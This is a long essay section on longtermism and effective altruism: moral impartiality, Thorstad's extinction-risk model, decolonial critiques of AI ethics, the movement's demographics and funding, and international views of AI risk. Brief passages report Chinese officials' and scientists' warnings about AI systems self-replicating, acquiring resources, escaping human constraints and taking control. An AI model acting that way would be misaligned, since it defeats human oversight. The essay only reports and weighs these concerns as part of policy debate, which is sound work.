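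Impartiality is therefore not a European invention. But the Confucian philosopher Mencius attacked Mozi's doctrine, arguing that caring for everyone alike amounts to denying one's own father, and Confucian thought came to dominate imperial China. In *Will MacAskill*, a podcast interview from shortly before the book came out, Patel asked why effective altruism had succeeded. MacAskill cited the Mohists as evidence that its success was partly luck, since people had promoted similar ideas many times without winning much support. This history supports the claim that people in very different cultures can arrive at impartiality, but not that they generally do.

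### Safeguards against imposing one set of values

MacAskill doesn't think his own culture has found the moral truth. He told Patel that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress, and that we should not lock in the Western values we happen to have. He and Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, would debate what a good future is before doing anything irreversible.

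Their other safeguard is to account for moral uncertainty by giving some weight to each moral theory that might be right. Someone who is fairly sure, but not certain, of the total view should still hesitate before acting on its stranger conclusions. This protects against fanaticism, but the protection depends on who assigns the weights. A philosopher who finds a tradition implausible will give it little weight, and a tradition that doesn't rank outcomes is hard to fit into the calculation.

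Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, accepts that MacAskill's intentions are good but objects to his use of "we" when he writes about which values should guide the future. He argues that longtermists presume to legislate for humanity without authority or consent from the living. MacAskill wants the future's values to be open-minded and exploratory, but many people hold moral views that are neither, and Schliesser thinks real pluralism has to tolerate them too. He predicts resistance from people who find themselves implicated in ends they consider repugnant, such as human enhancement. MacAskill could answer that he wants to stop anyone from settling early which values should guide the future. Even so, a devout community that regards some questions as settled would have to treat its faith as one hypothesis among many to join the debate on his terms.

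MacAskill's more recent work does more to answer this objection. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, the research institute where he now works, he and Fin Moorhouse warn against taking the spread of liberal values as a sign that they are correct, because the people who judge modern Western values to be an improvement were shaped by them. They suggest that the world's values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first. They also doubt that people would agree about the good even with superintelligent advisers, since people who have different starting points and reflect in different ways may come to disagree more.

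They put more hope in compromise and "moral trade", in which each side gives up what it cares about less. For example, people with ordinary moral views might turn the Milky Way into the utopia they want, while total utilitarians take the other reachable galaxies. This is a generous way to treat disagreement, but it suits only people who see the galaxies as something to divide up.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, rejects Bostrom's rule that impartial altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the whole future 5% less valuable. If a future with neither extinction nor this government is worth 100, refusing the government gives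 an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. Under Bostrom's rule, altruists should accept it, but MacAskill and Assadi would refuse. They want longtermists to work for widely distributed power and moral reflection before any lock-in.

MacAskill also now argues against aiming at any particular utopia. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) he writes that "any utopia we design today would look abhorrent to our more-enlightened descendants". He proposes aiming for a society that keeps its options open and has goods that would be useful whatever people later decide they want. His provisional list of these goods includes material abundance and technological capability. Many people would welcome both, but a community that values restraint, or a stable relationship with its land, might not agree that having more of them is useful for every purpose.

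These changes make longtermism less vulnerable to the charge that it would permanently lock in one culture's values, but they also make agreement harder. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Against Maxipok* points out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would have much more trouble agreeing on which values or decision procedures to entrench. Survival is the longtermist goal that the most people could share, and MacAskill now thinks longtermists should look well beyond it.

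### How impartial premises gave a partial result

Critics most often illustrate the dangers of longtermist impartiality with a passage by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, he observed that rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers, so saving a life there may do more for later generations. He wrote that it now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal". Torres quoted the passage in 2021 to argue that longtermism could support white supremacy.

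Beckstead treated a life in a rich country and a life in a poor one as equally valuable in themselves. His result favours the rich country because he compared the two lives' effects on everyone who comes later. Workers in rich countries produce more partly because they have better schools, hospitals and machines, and some of those countries grew rich through empire. A rule that favours whoever can now contribute most to the future will therefore tend to favour people who have already benefited from history, even if the person applying it has no prejudice.

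Longtermists reply that other things are far from equal. MacAskill told Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that money can help the extreme poor roughly 100 or 1,000 times as much as people in rich countries. A few thousand dollars can save a child's life in a poor country, while the American government will normally spend millions to save one at home. Beckstead's own giving fits this view. He joined Giving What We Can in 2010, when it dealt only with global poverty, and gave away thousands of dollars as a graduate student living on about $20,000 a year.

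That answers the accusation about what longtermists do with their money, but it defends the principle less well because it relies on today's prices. If someone estimated that saving a life in a rich country had 5,000 times the long-run benefit of saving one in a poor country, the difference in price would no longer outweigh the difference in benefit. Total utility alone would then give no reason against favouring the rich country. Someone who also gives priority to the worst off, or who thinks fairness matters in itself, would still have a reason against it.

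Defenders of longtermism add that extinction would kill the global poor along with everyone else, and that ignoring future people means ignoring billions who will be neither white nor Western. Both points are true, but if the world keeps getting richer, most of those future people will be better off than a family in extreme poverty today. Moving a donation from malaria nets to AI safety may benefit more people of every race but leave some of today's worst-off people without help.

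### Thorstad's model

People who accept every value in the longtermist argument can still disagree about its conclusion. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts longtermist ethics, including the total view, for the sake of argument and asks what follows from longtermists' own high estimates of risk.

He starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving this century is 1−*r*, the chance of surviving two is (1−*r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

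*v*(1−*r*) + *v*(1−*r*)² + *v*(1−*r*)³ + … = *v*(1−*r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20% per century, that comes to only 4*v*, compared with 999*v* at a risk of 0.1%. Anyone who thinks every century is very dangerous must also expect humanity's future to be short.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which is this century's value plus the expected value of the centuries after it. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. Because *r* cancels out, halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth 0.5*v*.

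Halving the risk of extinction would still gain half the value of a century, which is an enormous benefit, and a project that could do it would deserve a great deal of money. But the gain can never exceed the value of one century, *v*, no matter how many trillions of people might live later. Thorstad notes that if a project reduced the risk by one trillionth, lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

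Longtermists can avoid this result if the present danger is temporary. Under what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall very low once humanity learns to manage its new technologies. If it falls to 0.01% per century after this one, surviving this century is worth about 10,000*v*. Halving a 20% risk this century raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, which is worth about 1,000*v*. The table applies Thorstad's formulas under several assumptions, all with a 20% risk this century.

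| Assumption | Gain from halving the risk |
|---|---|
| Risk stays at 20% for ever | 0.5*v* |
| Risk stays at 20%, and the reduction applies in every century | 5*v* |
| Risk stays at 20%, but the value of a century grows with the square of time | 22.5*v* |
| Risk falls to 0.01% after this century | about 1,000*v* |
| Risk falls to 0.01% after ten centuries | about 135*v* |
| Risk falls to 0.01% after twenty centuries | about 15*v* |

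The danger has to pass soon and almost completely. If it lasts twenty centuries, humanity will probably not survive to enjoy the safety that follows, so surviving this century is worth far less. Thorstad argues that the time of perils hypothesis is not well supported.

Two people with identical impartial values can thus differ by a factor of 2,000 over what the same work is worth if only one of them expects wisdom, space settlement or a well-behaved superintelligence to make humanity safe within a century or so. No one has observed a civilisation pass through such a dangerous period, so there is little evidence to correct a guess that everyone in a small community happens to share. This forecast is at least as open to the charge of parochialism as the moral premises are.

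### Three decolonial challenges

Decolonial critics examine how ideas and institutions preserve the power relations and the ranking of knowledge that colonial rule established. Three influential works from 2020 apply this approach to AI. They deal mainly with the ethics of systems that companies and governments are already building, so using them to criticize longtermism requires further argument.

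In "Decolonial AI", Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, two of them researchers at DeepMind, cite Cambridge Analytica's trial of campaign tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections, where people had less legal protection. They also point out that a few rich countries dominate the writing of AI ethics guidelines meant for the whole world. Whoever writes principles such as fairness and transparency decides which harms count as unfair and who has to explain what to whom, even though the principles may sound neutral. They want the centre to learn from the periphery instead of only teaching it. Their objection is to how people make rules for AI, and it doesn't show that future people matter less. It applies to longtermism when longtermists go from saying that everyone counts to deciding for everyone which risks come first.

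Sabelo Mhlambi argues in a paper for Harvard's Carr Center that Western thought has treated rationality as the mark of a person, that colonisers used this standard to deny full personhood to those they called irrational, and that AI developers have inherited it. He contrasts this with *ubuntu*, a southern African ethic often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". On this view, personhood is relational, and a system that isolates people or turns their data into a commodity harms them even if each individual has agreed to its terms.

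Mhlambi criticizes AI governance and the business of surveillance, but his account of the person also conflicts with the total view. If relationships partly make people who they are, adding up each person's wellbeing leaves something out. A future of isolated minds in simulated bliss might score highly and still lack what makes a life human. *Ubuntu* still gives people a reason to care about their descendants, but a different one, which is that they belong to the same community. The South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose describes this community as including the living, the dead and those not yet born.

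A relational standard can exclude people too. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that people achieve personhood through their community and can fail at it. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought this went too far and argued that individuals have rights regardless of what their community thinks of them. Their dispute shows that African ethics, like Western ethics, is not a single doctrine.

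The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence* position paper grew out of workshops in Hawaiʻi in 2019. Its contributors decline to speak with one Indigenous voice. Their guidelines begin with locality, because Indigenous knowledge is often rooted in a specific territory, and they ask designers to follow the protocols of the people a system will affect. A Hawaiian community and a Cree community might then want different systems, and neither would have to show that its choice was right for humanity. This challenges the goal of building one general system for everyone, but it is a weaker objection to efforts to prevent pandemics or wars, which no community can prevent alone.

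More recent work addresses visions of AGI more directly. In "Abundant Intelligences" (2025), Jason Edward Lewis, who edited the position paper, and his co-authors argue that AI research rests on too narrow an idea of intelligence, and they propose building it from several Indigenous knowledge systems. The journalist Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI* (2025), compares AI companies to colonial empires that take resources and cheap labour while promising to benefit all humanity. As an alternative, she describes Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that built speech recognition for its own language with its community's consent. *Whose Safety?*, the 2026 paper on anti-Blackness, directs the criticism at the field of AI safety itself. Hao's comparison fits companies better than philosophers. A firm can use talk of humanity's future to excuse how it treats workers in Kenya, but this doesn't show that concern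 for the future is only an excuse.

### Who formulates the standard

One reply is that condemning colonialism appeals to a universal standard. Anyone who says that conquest and forced labour were wrong means that they were wrong everywhere, even where colonisers approved of them. If moral standards held only within a culture, the colonisers could have defended their actions by the standards of their own. The Nigerian-born philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes the related argument in *Against Decolonisation* (2022) that treating modern and liberal ideas as the West's property slights the Africans who adopted and reworked them.

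The reply succeeds against a thorough relativist, but "Decolonial AI" is not a relativist paper. Its objection to who gets to formulate standards is compatible with some standards binding everyone. The Haitian Revolution is a good example. France declared the rights of man in 1789 but kept hundreds of thousands of people enslaved in its richest colony. The people who rebelled there in 1791 didn't need to reject universal rights. Their revolt forced France to apply its principle to them, which changed what the principle meant in practice.

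Longtermists have no reason in principle to resist this demand, since a process that excludes most of humanity is likely to miss arguments as well as interests. But in the moral trade that Forethought describes, people's influence depends on the power they hold, and those who own little have little to offer. Forethought recommends spreading power more widely before any such bargaining begins, which would give them something to bargain with.

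## Who holds and funds these views, and who shares the worry about AI

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made the best-known case that fear of superintelligence reflects the social position of the people who feel it. In the New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016), she complained that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars while sexism and racism were going into software already in use. She wrote that the loudest people in the debate were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat might be "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator", but that for people who already face bias, "the threats are here".

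Crawford's essay makes a claim about who fears AI and also claims that their fear distracts everyone else from present harms. Robert Hart disputed the second claim in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017). He accepted that present harms were serious, citing software that wrongly labelled Black people as likely reoffenders twice as often as white people. But he said nobody had offered evidence that worrying about superintelligence drew attention away from such harms. He thought the opposite more likely, citing a new Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence that got its $13 million largely through the work of a sister centre on existential risk.

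Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested the claim in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and present harms remained their greater concern throughout. This is good evidence about newspaper readers but weaker evidence about foundations, because money they spend on one risk is not available for another.

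### Who answers the movement's survey

Crawford's claim about who fears superintelligence is harder to test, because nobody keeps a register of such people. The closest substitute is a survey of effective altruists by the think tank Rethink Priorities. The 2024 round had 2,078 respondents, who answered an open call, *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), that local group organisers also passed to their members.

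Elsey and Moss found in *EA Survey 2024* that about 69% of respondents were men, 26% were women, and 75% described themselves as white. Among those who named a university they had attended, about 30% named one of the world's top 25. The survey also found that 34% lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain and 32% elsewhere in Europe. Low- and middle-income countries together supplied about 7% of the sample, though most of the world's people live there. The white share of the effective altruism movement has fallen slowly from 88.5% in 2017, and people who joined recently are less often white or male than those who joined early. Politically, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left and only 7% called themselves libertarian, so the early Extropians' libertarian outlook is a poor guide to respondents' politics.

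Not all effective altruists are longtermists, however. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss asked respondents how the movement should divide its resources. On average, respondents gave about 35% to longtermist causes and 37% to helping people in the near term. Highly engaged respondents gave longtermist causes 39%, and less engaged respondents gave them 30%. Men gave longtermist causes a marginally larger share, and white respondents did not differ substantially from others. In the 2022 survey, men, white respondents and younger people all leaned towards longtermist causes, even after the researchers allowed for other factors. The two surveys measured the preference differently, so the change may not be a real trend.

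Nobody knows the movement's true composition, and a self-selected sample can't show it. The researchers suspect that less engaged people are less likely to reply, and since those people are also less supportive of longtermism, the survey probably overstates support for it. But selection would have to be extreme to produce the survey's imbalance between men and women. If the movement were half women, men would have to be more than two and a half times as likely as women to respond.

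Crawford was therefore right about the general social position of this group, or at least of its active members. That position affects what they are likely to overlook. For decades, carmakers relied on crash-test dummies modelled on an average man. The measurements were accurate, and the fact that men had taken them was no reason to doubt them, but engineers learned too little about how women get hurt. Similarly, the soundness of the argument that a superintelligent system might escape control does not depend on who makes it. But a community with few members from poor countries could still fail to notice other dangers, or misjudge how its proposals would work under a weak or corrupt government.

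The people who run AI companies have more power over the technology than the average effective altruist, and they don't agree among themselves either. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025 for signs of excessive faith in technology. He found a broad range of views, which grew more polarised after the launch of ChatGPT. The sample is small and the texts are polished, but this range suggests that the executives shouldn't be treated as a bloc.

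### Where the money comes from

Funding gives much stronger support to the claim that a few rich people have too much influence. In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) announced that it would give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had gone into finance to earn money to give away. The fund's chief executive was Nick Beckstead, whose thesis compared saving lives in rich and poor countries. The launch announcement listed MacAskill as one of the fund's team of four, though critics and journalists usually call him an unpaid adviser. The first open round drew about 1,700 applications. One commenter had warned that a small team judging short proposals quickly would rely on applicants' eminence, which would favour elite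 British and American institutions and organisations the movement already knew.

By September the fund had awarded $160 million. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, lists $10 million for a start-up developing a universal COVID-19 vaccine, $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview, a grant-making organisation that listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. The last two grants show how few people were involved in giving and receiving the money. The fund also offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, whose trustees looked into the source of the money and turned it down.

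FTX collapsed in November 2022 after customers rushed to withdraw deposits that it could not repay. The fund's leaders resigned together, saying they expected many promised grants to go unpaid. MacAskill, who had earlier tried to interest Musk in buying Twitter with Bankman-Fried, wrote of his "utter rage" and said that anyone who committed fraud had abandoned the principles of effective altruism. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and the movement's other major donor, said that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient way to rationalise it, and that "either is bad". A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year after the collapse.

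Bankman-Fried's fraud is not evidence that longtermism is false, and most longtermists had no way of knowing about it. The more lasting problem was that one man's bankruptcy could remove so much of the field's funding in a week.

The field still depends on very few sources of funding. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that organisations following effective altruist principles directed about $2 billion from some 86,000 donors in 2025. About 80% of the money passed through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. Coefficient Giving has relied mainly on the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, though it more than doubled the money it directed for other donors.

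Half of the $2 billion went to global health, and about 30% went to reducing global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Funding for catastrophic risks is far more concentrated than funding overall. Coefficient Giving directed about $1 billion, roughly half of it to these risks, which by Moore's rounded figures is five-sixths of the whole network's spending on them. A few funders did not report, so the true share may be somewhat lower, but tens of thousands of small donors clearly have little say over this part of the budget.

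Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may change who the big donors are. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That is more than fifty times what the whole network directed in 2025. The founders have not promised all of it to effective altruist causes, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. If much of the money goes to AI safety, the field will have more donors than it had under Moskovitz, but they will hold stakes in a company whose products the field is supposed to scrutinise. Having more donors therefore won't be enough to make the field independent.

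### Rushkoff's account of the bunker

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff gives a less flattering picture of how rich people think about catastrophe. In *Survival of the Richest* (2022), he recalls travelling to a luxury resort to give what he thought would be a talk about the future of technology. Instead, five wealthy men from technology investing and hedge funds asked him questions, including whether New Zealand or Alaska would fare better in the climate crisis. One had nearly finished building a bunker and asked how he could keep authority over his guards after "the event", their name for whatever would bring society down. The men considered putting secret locks on the food supply or making the guards wear disciplinary collars, while Rushkoff suggested treating the guards well now.

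The story is weak evidence. Rushkoff does not name the men, nobody else has confirmed the conversation, and he doesn't say that any of them was a longtermist or built AI. Their plan is also close to the opposite of longtermism, since a bunker protects its owner but does nothing to prevent the disaster. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is a better documented case. He told the New Yorker in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in California he could fly to. The disasters he mentioned included an attack by AI. His remarks show that one leading developer was preparing privately for disaster while building the technology he feared, but not how common that is.

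### What the metrics leave out

Concentrated money matters more if the people who distribute it all measure success in the same way. That is the main complaint in *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), a collection of essays edited by the feminist scholars Carol J. Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen. Most of its contributors work in animal advocacy, where they have watched effective altruist funders become powerful.

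A sanctuary might look after a few hundred rescued animals for the rest of their lives, while a campaign that persuades a supermarket to stop buying eggs from caged hens might affect millions. A funder who compares animals helped per dollar will choose the campaign. The contributors reply that a sanctuary also changes how people see animals, and that nobody counts this effect. Adams draws on the ethics of care, a feminist tradition that starts from attention to particular individuals and treats the resulting feelings as a source of knowledge. More fundamentally, Crary argues that recognising an injustice takes a sensitivity that people acquire by living in a social world, so someone who steps back to a neutral standpoint and counts welfare will miss some wrongs, however good the data.

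Several contributors add that grants have reshaped the movements that receive them. Brenda Sanders, who promotes vegan food in Black communities, argues that funders who refuse to fund such work uphold white supremacist ideas about which communities deserve support. John Sanbonmatsu complains that effective altruists overrate billionaires and underrate grassroots activists. In the foreword, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan says critics should judge a movement by its stated principles and by the people it empowers and silences.

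The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends those principles in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023), pointing out that every limited budget leaves somebody out. Oxfam's British chief executive had said it would be wrong to work only where schooling is cheap, because that would abandon children in South Sudan. If the money for 100 children there could educate 1,000 in Bangladesh, Chappell argues, choosing South Sudan would abandon 900 more children, who are less visible to the person choosing.

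He also denies that effective altruists must ignore whatever they can't measure precisely. They already fund work to prevent extinction on the basis of very rough estimates, and the record of the civil rights movement is evidence that activism can do enormous good. He argues that if the critics' evidence as a whole favours work for structural change, effective altruist principles already recommend that work, and if it doesn't, the critics have no good reason to prefer it.

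Chappell also defends billionaire giving. He argues that while billionaires exist, it is better that they spend their money on helping people effectively, and that someone can believe this and also campaign for a tax system under which there would be no billionaires. He thinks the critics underrate the harm done by discouraging donors. At about $5,000 for each life saved, talking one person out of giving $50,000 a year to the best health charities would lead to about ten more deaths a year. He also notes that some critics have a personal interest, since they compete for grants that effective altruists now award to others.

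Chappell is persuasive in principle, since nobody has a good reason to want a rich donor to do less good. His dilemma is less convincing in practice, because evidence costs money. A large organisation can pay for a trial that proves its worth, while a neighbourhood group may be doing just as well and have no such evidence to show a funder. Chappell says that anyone trying to do the most good should correct for this bias, but somebody has to notice it first. The critics are strongest on a question he explicitly sets aside, which is whether dependence on a few billionaires distorts the movement's culture. When one organisation directs most of the money for a cause, few other funders can make up for what its staff overlook. Crary's objection also remains, because rough estimates don't help with a wrong that the person making them can't see.

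### Chinese scientists and officials

Some prominent Chinese scientists also fear losing control of AI, so the worry is not limited to rich Westerners. In July 2023, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the United Nations Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (2024) in the journal Science with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI. Yao and Zhang also signed a statement in Beijing in March 2024 proposing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

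Western influence explains part of this. The Beijing meeting belonged to a series that grew out of FAR.AI, a Californian research group that has received money from Open Philanthropy. The scientists involved also read the same papers as their Western colleagues. Western influence is a less plausible explanation for what the Chinese state publishes. In September 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards issued an AI safety framework that listed, among other risks, AI systems that acquire resources on their own, replicate themselves and try to take control from humans.

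The Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi went further in the essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" (November 2026). According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. A LessWrong post that month, "Trump on superintelligence", reported that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thought no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. The party has its own reasons to dislike anything it can't control, and publishing a warning does not commit it to slowing down. Still, these texts are hard to reconcile with the idea that only one Western subculture worries about AI. They are weaker evidence against the charge of elitism, because eminent scientists and party theorists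 are elites too.

### What publics say

Large international opinion polls reach beyond elites but rarely cover catastrophe. Gallup interviewed about 154,000 people in 142 countries for the Lloyd's Register Foundation's 2019 World Risk Poll. Interviewers asked whether machines that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next twenty years. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 49% expected mostly harm, compared with 47% in North America, 43% in Europe and 11% in East Asia. In China, 9% expected mostly harm and 59% mostly help. The Chinese public was much more optimistic about AI than the scientists and officials who later wrote about losing control of it, though the poll came before ChatGPT and did not mention loss of control.

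The Pew Research Center published a newer comparison in October 2025, covering 25 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, India, Indonesia, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Pew asked more than 28,000 adults outside the United States and about 5,000 within it whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned and 16% more excited. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned, as were 48% of Brazilians, but only 16% of South Koreans. This doesn't look like a division between the West and everyone else. Many people had also heard little about AI. About half of adults in the United States, Germany and Japan said they had heard a lot, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya.

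Neither poll shows how many people fear extinction, because both count a Brazilian who worries about fraud or unemployment as concerned, along with an American who expects a machine takeover. In June 2025, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 43% said they were very or somewhat concerned. This suggests the fear extends well beyond Silicon Valley, but the poll covers only one rich country.

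Some governments in poorer regions have officially expressed worry about AI. In November 2023, Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most advanced AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Diplomats sign such texts for many reasons, including to be invited to later meetings, so the signatures don't show whether their citizens worry about AI catastrophe.

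### Support for a posthuman future

People can fear an AI catastrophe without wanting a posthuman future. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) says the possibility of AI threatening humanity's survival demands serious attention. It also warns that people who look to AI for the fulfilment they once sought in God are making an idol. The Chinese texts also contain calls for AI to stay under human control, which is hardly compatible with handing the future to digital successors.

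Even among effective altruists, the more extreme hopes have limited support. Pedersen and Moss asked them whether most of the future's expected value comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. Respondents were mildly sceptical on average, with one large group strongly disagreeing and another neither agreeing nor disagreeing. Someone could reject that statement and still welcome posthumans, but the answers suggest that not everyone in the movement shares the vision Torres describes of a future with trillions of uploaded people.

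Polls of the general public have covered milder enhancements. In 2021, Pew asked 10,260 Americans about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information faster and more accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, and 56% thought it would be bad. In a survey of 20 countries and territories that Pew published in 2020, a median of 70% approved of changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would be born with, but only 14% approved of doing so to make a baby more intelligent. India was the exception, with 64% in favour. People who want more intelligent children don't necessarily want software to replace humanity, but on this question the transhumanist position was far more popular in India than in the Western countries where the movement began.
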